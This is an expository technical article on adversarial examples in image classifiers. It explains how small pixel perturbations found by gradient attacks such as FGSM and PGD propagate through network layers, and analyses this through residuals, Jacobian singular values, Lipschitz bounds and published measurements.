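# Adversarial examples as perturbations of a network's internal features

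## What are adversarial examples, and how can one be followed through a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, might label a picture "panda", then label it "wombat" after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for any viewer to notice. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses this pair of animals to illustrate a formal definition. If x is the original image and δ is the change, or perturbation, then x + δ is an adversarial example to x when δ is smaller than a set size, a human would put both images in the same class, and the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong. Other definitions are looser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) requires only a wrong label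 within the permitted distance, so an image that the classifier already got wrong would also count. The stricter definition suits the study of a network's interior because it pairs a run that ends correctly with a nearly identical run that does not.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that they found the perturbations with a numerical optimiser, and that on some datasets people could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals. Networks with different architectures or training data often misclassified the same altered image. Research on people who manipulate the inputs of learning systems goes back at least to 2004, but the finding that accurate deep networks failed on such small changes was new.

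An attack changes an image's pixels, which changes the activations in each of the network's layers and finally the label.

### Layers, features and logits

A neural network computes its answer in steps called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and every later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it.

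The outputs of a layer are called its activations, or features. For an unaltered image x, the features of a chosen layer form a vector h(x), called the clean features. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the final features. The network's prediction is the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

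Suppose a made-up classifier has two classes, panda and wombat, and only two features before its last layer. A photograph of a panda gives h(x) = (3, 1). The panda logit equals the first feature, so it is 3. The wombat logit is 1.5 times the second feature, so it is 1.5. The panda logit is larger by 1.5, which gives panda a probability of about 82%.

That winning margin is a weighted sum of the features, 1 × 3 − 1.5 × 1. The weights (1, −1.5) form a vector w, the readout direction, along which the last layer separates the two classes. From here on, the score means the margin w · h(x), which is positive for panda and negative for wombat. In a classifier with more classes, each pair of classes has its own readout direction, which is one class's weight vector minus the other's.

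For the features just before the logits, the readout direction is the same for every image. For earlier features, it is the direction in which the score rises fastest at a particular point, and it can vary between points because the later layers are not linear. ReLU networks are easier to analyze because, as Petersen and Zech point out, they consist of affine pieces, regions of the input space where the network behaves exactly like a linear classifier with a constant added. The simple arithmetic is exact when x and x + δ lie in the same piece and approximate when they don't.

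### Limits on the perturbation

Without a limit on δ, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a wombat. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one (a targeted attack). The threat model usually restricts the attacker's capabilities by setting a limit ε on the size of δ, under one of two measures.

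The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) has ℓ∞ norm 0.03 and ℓ2 norm 0.052, while (0.05, 0, 0) has both norms equal to 0.05. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 therefore allows the first and forbids the second, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.05 does the reverse.

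The two measures can differ greatly on real images. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) let each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale of 256, or 0.0625 on a scale of 0 to 1. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 such values. If all of them change by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of δ is about 24.

Neither norm captures what people can see. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited", but defend them on the practical ground that a model that fails under such a well-defined limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. More importantly for the network's interior, Xie and colleagues note that the limit applies only to pixels, and the threat model does not restrict how far the features may move.

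### How attackers find a perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Training and attacks both use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight (in training) or pixel value (in an attack) increases.

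The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. If the slopes for three pixels are (2, −0.1, 0.4) and ε is 0.03, then δ is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the loss rises by roughly 0.03 × 2.5 = 0.075. Only the sign of each slope affects δ. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best single step is proportional to the gradient, so nearly all of the change goes to the first pixel. The choice of norm therefore affects both δ and the changes it causes in later layers. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, gave to a photograph. They attributed this weakness to networks behaving too much like linear models.

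Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one. The attacker often starts from a random point within the permitted range. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel that is further than ε from its original value back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it on handwritten digits and small photographs from 100,000 random starts per image, and the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. The end points were still far apart, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. One image therefore has many adversarial examples, and a measurement taken inside the network on one of them may not hold for the others.

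Such a search finds failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters, which is needed to compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either craft δ on another model and hope it transfers, or query the target model and learn from its outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box level between these two and a no-box level with no direct access, and describes white-box testing as the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks. To follow δ through the layers, a researcher needs the network's activations, but can get them by running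 the original and perturbed images through the network, even if δ came from a black-box attack.

Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked images. At each step, an attack such as PGD perturbs images to fool the current network, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min–max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimise the highest loss the attacker can cause. In 2017, their network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had 46% accuracy under white-box PGD.

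In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with the gradient sign method. The ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel, and error on attacked digits was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Their explanation is that noise with an average of zero has, on average, a dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it usually changes a weighted sum very little. These networks were small, but the argument about dot products does not depend on their size.

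### The residual

To follow an adversarial example through a network, run the clean image and the attacked image separately, record the features at the same layer, and subtract:

r = h(x + δ) − h(x)

The vector r is the residual. (The name is unrelated to "residual networks", which are architectures with shortcut connections between layers.) Each layer has its own r, and the residual at the input is δ.

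In the panda example, suppose the attack changes the features from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.8). The residual is r = (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, while the clean feature vector has length 3.16. The panda logit falls to 2.4 and the wombat logit rises to 2.7, so the score drops from 1.5 to −0.3 and the label changes from panda to wombat.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine between r and h(x) is about −0.32, a weak negative relation, while the cosine between the attacked and clean features is 0.95. The second cosine is high because the attacked features are the clean features plus a shorter vector, r. It would be high for almost any residual of this length, so it is not evidence that the change is harmless.

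Any residual r is the sum of a part parallel to the clean features h(x) and a part orthogonal to them. The parallel part is a × h(x), where a is the dot product of r and h(x) divided by the squared length of h(x). Here a = −1/10. The orthogonal part is r − a × h(x).

| Part of r | Vector | Length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to h(x) | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0.32 | −0.15 |
| Orthogonal to h(x) | (−0.3, 0.9) | 0.95 | −1.65 |
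| Whole residual | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | −1.80 |

The parallel part has little effect because it only rescales the clean features, and therefore the score, which falls from 1.5 to 1.35. When the last layer adds no constant, rescaling cannot change the predicted class unless a falls below −1, which would reverse the features' direction. The orthogonal part alone flips the label. It changes the features to (2.7, 1.9) and the score to −0.15, even though the cosine between the residual and the clean features is then exactly zero.

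Reversing the orthogonal part of the residual and keeping the parallel part gives (0, −1). Its length is still 1, its cosine with h(x) is still −0.32, and the new features still have cosine 0.95 with the old. But the score rises to 3, which favors the panda more strongly than the clean score did. The two cases differ in the projection of r on the readout direction (w · r divided by the length of w), which correlation with the clean features does not determine. For the attack this projection is −0.998, so the residual points almost directly against w. The clean features lie 0.83 from the boundary between the classes, so the shift is enough to cross it.

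### Two accounts of the residual

Researchers have described r in two broad ways, which we can call the "additive-noise account" and the "residual-correlation account." Few of the researchers use these names.

In the additive-noise account, the attacked features are the clean features plus a disturbance, which many versions assume is independent of the clean features. Xie and colleagues, who put the idea most plainly, compared feature maps for clean and attacked images in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A feature map shows the activation of one feature at each position in the image. In one example, the attack made the network mistake a digital clock for a space heater. The clean map was active mainly over meaningful parts of the picture, while the attacked map was also active across irrelevant regions. They concluded that such "hallucinated" activations can overwhelm the true signal. They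 also wrote that this noise is hard to measure across models and that it depends on the data because an attacker generates it, so their version does not assume independence. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) ties adversarial examples to the errors that classifiers make under random Gaussian noise in the input. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) still uses the vocabulary of noise, treating the pixel perturbation as "a specialized form of noise".

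The strict form of the account, in which r has an average of zero and no preferred direction, predicts that the harm depends on the length of r relative to the distance from the boundary. It also predicts that random noise of the same length, added at the same layer, flips about as many labels as the attack does. This is plausible in the two-feature example, where about 19% of all residuals of length 1 would flip the panda. But real layers are much wider, and with 512 features a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the readout direction. If the boundary were at the same distance, a random residual would need to be about nineteen times as long for its typical shift to reach the boundary. An attack that succeeds with a short residual in a wide layer is therefore evidence against the strict form.

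On the residual-correlation account, r depends systematically on the clean features, on the features of other classes, or on the readout direction. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) looks for such dependence in the logits. It feeds the network the image, the perturbation δ alone and their sum, then compares the logit vectors using the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC). The PCC is the cosine between two vectors after each vector's own average is subtracted from it, and it also ranges from −1 to 1. (For vectors of two numbers it is nearly always 1 or −1, so the panda example uses the plain cosine.) In a non-linear network, the response to δ alone is not the same as r, so this method can disagree with a direct measurement of r.

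*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) instead traces the dependence to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on clean data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces it to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a change along one also changes others.

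If r is systematic in any of these ways, attacks on many images should give residuals with a consistent projection onto the readout direction, often towards the features of the class that the network wrongly outputs. Random noise of the same length should do much less damage. Rotating the residual without changing its length should usually restore the correct label, as it does for the panda.

Some measurements fit either account. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between an image's features and the centre of each class at each layer. Clean images move towards the centre of their own class through the layers, while adversarial images stray from that path. A threshold on this similarity detected 80.28% of the adversarial examples in ResNet-20, a small classifier. But random noise would also move features away from the correct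 centre, so a steady approach to one wrong centre would be better evidence that the perturbation pushes features in a particular direction.

The results of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) are ambiguous in the same way. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the last stage of a ResNet18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did, while images from the gradient sign method activated almost the same number (1.02 times). The paper attributes the extra features to interference between overlapping features. But plain noise would activate extra features too, and the difference between the attacks could simply mean that PGD leaves a longer residual.

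The residual r can be independent of the clean features h(x) without being random. Suppose a universal perturbation, a single δ that causes errors on most images, produced the same residual every time, pointing against the readout direction w. Across the images, r would be independent of h(x), as the usual noise model requires, but it would lower every score by the same amount. Because a lack of correlation with the clean features wouldn't rule this out, we also need to measure r's projection on w. We need to measure its length too. In the panda example, r is almost a third as long as the clean features, even though no pixel has visibly changed.

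## How does a tiny change to the input become a large change inside the network?

A neuron adds up many inputs, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to one large change. Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this fact. For a sum with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the total by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each input can change by at most ε. An attacker gets the largest increase with a gradient-sign step. The gradient of the sum is w, so this step raises inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers inputs with negative weights by ε. No terms cancel, so the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

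A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with weights of 1 or −1, shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 if every input changes by 0.01 and the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The two perturbations have the same size under both norms and differ only in their alignment with w. Alignment makes the shift √n times larger than is typical for random signs, which is 100 times here and would be 1,000 times for a million inputs.

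The effect doesn't need a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. (The digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after a change of this size.)

But weights of size 1 exaggerate the effect. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training usually starts from weights of typical size 1/√n for n inputs, which keeps activations at roughly the same scale from layer to layer. With 10,000 inputs, the weights are about 0.01, and the aligned changes shift the total by 1 instead of 100. If the inputs are around 1 in size, though, the clean total is typically also about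 1, so changing each input by 1% is still enough to cancel it.

The shift now grows as √n rather than n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for nearly all common feed-forward architectures at initialisation, when the weights are still random. In their experiments, the trend persisted after ordinary and adversarial training. Increasing the penalty on the size of the gradient weakened the trend and eventually removed it.

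### From one sum to many layers

When δ is small, the residual at a chosen layer of a deep network is approximately

r ≈ Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one feature changes as one pixel value increases. By the chain rule, J is a product with one pair of factors per layer:

J = DₖWₖ … D₂W₂D₁W₁

Here W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, and D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Different images switch on different ReLUs, so each image has its own J.

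A matrix stretches some directions more than others. For any J, there are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 (the right singular vectors) that J turns into perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … (the left singular vectors). It stretches each one by a factor called a singular value, so Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, with σ₁ the largest. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, use this to compute how much a perturbation grows. If αᵢ is the part of δ that lies along vᵢ, then

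length of r ≈ √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

Suppose J has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 30 and 999 singular values of 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 along v₁ gives a residual of length 3. A random perturbation of the same length spreads about evenly over all 1,000 directions and gives a residual of length only about 0.14. Strong growth therefore requires both a large singular value and a perturbation aligned with the matching singular vector. The sum of 10,000 inputs is the simplest case. Its J has a single row, w, and its only non-zero singular value is the length of w, which is 100.

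The label depends on how far r moves the features along the readout direction w, and to first order the score changes by w · Jδ. Among perturbations of a given length, the most damaging one lies along Jᵀw or directly against it, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The component of Jᵀw along vᵢ is σᵢ(uᵢ · w), so the most damaging perturbation is weighted towards input directions that the layers stretch a lot and map to feature directions with a large component along w.

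The stretching usually matters more. Suppose the singular values are 30 and 1, and w lies almost entirely along u₂, with a cosine of only 0.1 with u₁. The best perturbation still has a cosine of 0.95 with v₁, so most of the residual r lies along u₁. This conflicts with the strict additive-noise account, in which r has no preferred direction.

### Why the simplest bound is so loose

A weight matrix can stretch a change by at most its largest singular value, called its spectral norm, and a ReLU never lengthens the difference between two vectors. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit on the growth of any perturbation. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 could stretch δ by a factor of at most 1,024. The product is easy to compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as probably the most popular bound for large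 networks.

However, a network can reach this bound only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they stretch every vector by a factor of 10. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that a single direction sets each layer's norm, and that the product of the norms can grossly overestimate how much the whole network can stretch a change to its input. The bound also doesn't account for ReLUs that are off.

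In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product for one network was 997.5. A tighter method gave 406.7, and the largest value measured on data was 27.9. The gap between the product and the measured value widens with depth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product for ResNet-50 with the largest spectral norm of J they found on a sample of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

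The network's true maximum lies between these two figures, and Khromov and Singh give good evidence that it is near the lower one. In a toy problem with two inputs, they could search the whole input space. The product was 389, the largest value at the training points was 136, and the search found a maximum of 144.

Even the true maximum slope may be a poor measure of the network's sensitivity at a particular image. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the example of an ideal robust classifier that is flat around every real image and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. Its maximum slope is huge, but no small perturbation of a real image gets near where it occurs. The relevant quantity is the largest singular value of J at the image under attack.

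### Do attacks find the leading directions?

PGD should find the input directions that the network amplifies most, because it works much like the power method, which computes the leading singular vector of a matrix. The power method multiplies a random vector by the Jacobian J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. Each round multiplies the part along the singular vector vᵢ by σᵢ², so if the singular values are 30 and 1, the part along v₁ grows 900-fold relative to the part along v₂. PGD similarly sends a perturbed image forward through the network and a gradient back.

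Roth and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on J's operator norm, which is the most that J can stretch any perturbation under the chosen norms. First, all permitted perturbations must leave every ReLU in its original state. Second, the attack's step size must tend to infinity, so that each step overrides the previous one. Third, the attacker must maximise the distance between the clean and attacked logits rather than the usual loss.

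They also tested a seven-layer network on CIFAR10, without enforcing these conditions. The perturbations aligned most strongly with the leading singular vectors of J, and progressively less with later ones. Adversarial training shrank the singular values. Directly penalizing the largest singular value of J at the training images improved robustness about as much as adversarial training did. Penalizing the spectral norms of the separate layers barely changed the singular values or robustness, as one would expect if the product bound has little to do with real attacks.

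Under every training method, the perturbation aligned less closely with the leading singular vector as it grew. Roth and colleagues expected this, because J describes the network less accurately further from the clean image.

Rothauge and colleagues studied single units of ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, two CIFAR10 classifiers with shortcut connections. Most singular values of a typical unit were close to 1 because the shortcut passes the unit's input forward unchanged. When the researchers multiplied the shortcut by a constant, these singular values moved to that constant.

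They then compared attacks by the gradient sign method with random perturbations of the same size. Near the end of ResNet-110, the residual from the attack grew sharply in length while the random one shrank, even though fewer singular values were above 1 there than earlier in the network. Unlike the random residual, the attack's residual was much more closely aligned with the leading singular vector of the last unit than with those of earlier units. The formula above also predicted the growth from unit to unit well.

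Rothauge and colleagues could not explain why the alignment appeared so late, and they tested only one attack. The alignment may appear late because the attack follows the gradient of the loss, and earlier features affect the loss only through these last units.

Each image has its own J, but Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found that the leading directions overlap a good deal from image to image. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images at one hidden layer into a single matrix and computed the δ that this matrix stretched most, under an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best such universal perturbation for the image classifier VGG-19 changed the label of 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images, or 56% with only 16 images in the stack. For ResNet-50, the best result was 44%.

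The most amplified perturbations were not always the most damaging. The VGG-19 layer that gave the 60% result had a leading singular value of 785, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave only 52%. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the clean features, which varies between layers, but it is also consistent with the label depending on the direction of r as well as its length.

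### Where the sensitive directions come from

Those measurements date from 2017 to 2019 and cover the image classifiers of that time. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues trace a network's few very sensitive directions to structured compressibility. A layer has this property when a few neurons or a few singular values account for nearly all of its weight matrix, so engineers can delete the rest to save computing time.

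The overall size of a weight matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Compare three 100-by-100 matrices that all have a Frobenius norm of 10:

| Non-zero singular values | Largest possible stretch | Typical stretch of a random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal ones | 1 | 1 |
| 4 equal ones | 5 | 1 |
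| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Concentrating the same total in fewer directions helps an attacker and makes no difference to the typical effect of random noise.

Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let F be the Frobenius norm, h the layer's width, and k the number of dominant singular values. Let τ be the share of the singular values' sum that lies outside those k, and β the fraction by which the k-th falls short of the largest. Then

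σ₁ ≤ (1 − τ)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × F

For the matrix with four equal singular values, the bound is 25 and the true value is 5, so the formula is more useful for showing the trend than for estimating the value. A second theorem multiplies such bounds across layers and corrects for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers align. It assumes a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, whose layers are equally wide and equally compressible.

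An upper bound on sensitivity can't prove that a network is vulnerable, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on handwritten digits. They held the Frobenius norm of that layer fixed while pushing its weights towards fewer dominant singular values. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular vectors, and the residual grew relative to the clean features, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

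Robustness also fell as compressibility rose in ResNet18 and in vision transformers, which do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the more compressible ones remained less robust.

Another experiment separated the effect of compressibility from that of weight size. Larger weights made networks more vulnerable to perturbations computed for single images, but not to universal ones. Greater compressibility made them more vulnerable to both. This agrees with the results of Khrulkov and Oseledets, since if a layer's weights strongly stretch a direction, an attacker can use that direction on almost any image.

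### Vulnerability without dominant directions

A network can be vulnerable even if none of its layers has an unusually sensitive direction. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights. They proved that all the singular values of each layer very probably lie between two positive constants that do not depend on image size.

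Their main theorem applies to any fixed input with values between −1 and 1 and a network that chooses between two classes by the sign of its score. With at least 95% probability, a single gradient step flips the sign, and the length of this step does not grow with the number of values in the image. An image with N values has a length of about √N if most of the values are not close to zero. Ignoring constants, the perturbation is therefore about √N times smaller than the image, or about 388 times smaller for a 224-by-224 colour image.

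A slightly simpler version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, needs three facts that hold with high probability:

- The clean score is at most some constant a, in either direction.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 everywhere along this path. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score's sign flips.

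In these networks the residual never becomes large compared with the clean features. Each layer can stretch it only by a bounded factor and the number of layers is fixed, so its length stays bounded, while the clean features get longer as the layers get bigger. The label still changes because a random readout direction is almost at right angles to the clean features, which makes the clean score small. A short residual in the right direction can then reverse the score's sign.

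The theorem applies to untrained networks with random Gaussian weights. It also requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which rules out the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for the ReLU. The result shows that a network can be vulnerable without training, but not how much of this vulnerability training removes.

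If the required length of δ stays constant, larger images should need smaller changes to each pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this on trained networks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank each image in three collections (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures) to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to succeed 90% of the time. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about 6-fold from the smallest food images to the largest, and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

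The number of input values rose 39-fold, so if the length of δ (its ℓ2 norm) had stayed constant, the mean squared change per value would have fallen 39-fold. In the food networks, the typical change per value fell from 0.018 to 0.0075, but the length of δ rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Larger images were therefore easier to attack when measured by the change per pixel, but harder when measured by the ℓ2 norm.

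Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined another explanation, that the geometry of high-dimensional space puts most images close to a class boundary regardless of the classifier. The theorems behind this explanation assume that each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. In the researchers' data, the classes occupied tiny volumes that shrank further as the images got larger, so the theorems gave no useful predictions. The researchers did not determine whether the trend comes from the data, the geometry or the architecture.

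### When the first-order approximation fails

For a ReLU network, r = Jδ is exact only as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Suppose a neuron's total is −0.1 for the clean image. Its ReLU is off, so its output and slope are both zero. If δ raises the total by 0.3, the output becomes 0.2, but the Jacobian at x gives a change of zero. The exact formula replaces J with its average along the straight line from x to x + δ.

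Real attacks do switch ReLUs on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their gradient-sign versions lay in different affine pieces, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out a strict version of that assumption, in which both images lie in one piece. But crossing into another piece matters little if the slopes there are similar, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions of the rise in loss closely matched their experiments.

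Roth and colleagues measured the error of the linear approximation as the length of r − Jδ. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to about the size used in training. Ordinary networks were much less linear, and the largest singular value of J grew with distance from the clean image. The Jacobian at the clean image can therefore understate the amplification in ordinary networks, which are also the easiest to attack. PGD partly avoids this problem because it recomputes the gradient after every step.

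Small singular values can also mislead. According to *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), singular values near zero block the gradients that attackers use, and attacks become stronger when the attacker restores those gradients. The paper investigates whether the directions that intermediate layers stretch least are themselves a source of vulnerability. This could happen because a direction with no effect at x can have a large effect a short distance away, as with the neuron that was off in the example above.

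## How does the change grow from layer to layer in trained networks?

Researchers have measured this growth by computing the residual r at many layers of trained networks. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, called the growth the "error amplification effect". Later researchers also found that r usually grows, but they disagree about where. Some found most of the growth at the last layer, some found growth at every layer, and some found one large jump whose position varied with the data.

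### Length and direction in five networks

In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) followed attacks through five convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The networks were VGG-19, ResNet V2-50, SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201, and each classified over 99% of its training images correctly. The researchers measured r on 1,000 of these training images, which came from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They computed the perturbations on a sixth network, ResNet-18, using the gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it.

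The distance between the clean and attacked features was measured in two ways. One was the Euclidean distance (the length of r) divided by the number of features in the layer. The other was the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors and so ignores their lengths.

In four of the networks, the Euclidean distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the last layer, a fully connected one that computes the logits from all the final features. The cosine distance rose through the convolutional layers, with a dip in two of the networks, and fell almost to zero at the logits. In ResNet V2-50, by contrast, the cosine distance rose at the last layer, while the Euclidean distance there stayed comparatively small.

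In the other four networks, the attack must change the label through a small change in the direction of the logit vector. Yoon and colleagues inferred that it crosses the class boundary by changing the vector's length, but a change in length alone leaves the largest logit largest. The change in direction can be too small to show clearly in the cosine distance. For example, if the logits for panda and wombat go from (10, 9) to (19, 20), the vector roughly doubles in length and the cosine distance is only 0.003, but the label changes from panda to wombat.

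The curves also average over successful and failed attacks. Only two of the five sets of perturbed images fooled the networks most of the time. On the weakest set, the networks still classified 91% to 99% of the images correctly.

Yoon and colleagues then trained denoisers to turn attacked images back into the originals. On one of the stronger sets, a denoiser cut the mean squared pixel error by 64%, but VGG-19's accuracy rose only from 32% to 49%, and ResNet V2-50's from 41% to 71%. On the weakest set, the same denoiser more than tripled the pixel error, yet Inception-ResNet V2's accuracy rose from 91% to 98%. The size of the pixel change therefore predicts the loss of accuracy poorly, as one would expect if the direction of the change matters more.

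The type of last layer did not explain the jump, which remained when a convolutional layer replaced the last layer of DenseNet-201. Adding a PReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, reduced the Euclidean distance at the logits and increased the cosine distance. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, so these distances can change considerably without making a network more robust.

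### Growth relative to the clean features

A change of a given size matters less in a layer with large activations. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the size of the change in each feature map by the size of the clean map, measuring both as sums of absolute values. A ratio of 1 means the change is as large as the clean activations. The paper averages this ratio over the most sensitive feature maps in each layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10.

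Under PGD, the ratio rose layer by layer. With ε = 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale), it went from 1.18 at the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 at the thirteenth and last. In an adversarially trained copy of the network, the ratio at the last layer was only 0.66. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) likewise found that clean and attacked features differ strongly in ordinary networks but stay similar after adversarial training, for every learning scheme tested.

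The two copies of VGG-16 also responded differently to stronger attacks. Raising ε from 1 to 8 multiplied the last-layer ratio by 6 in the adversarially trained network but by only 1.7 in the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues took the ordinary network's smaller increase as a sign that its intermediate layers remove noise. But its ratio was already 1.08 at ε = 1, so the change may have been too large to keep growing in proportion. This would fit Roth and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks are much less linear than adversarially trained ones.

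With Gaussian noise, the ratio instead peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose through the later layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers respond strongly to fine-grained noise because they detect low-level features. Their noise came from a standard set of corrupted images with five preset strengths, so they did not match its size to that of the attack. The curves can therefore show where each kind of change grows, but not whether an attack grows more than noise of the same size.

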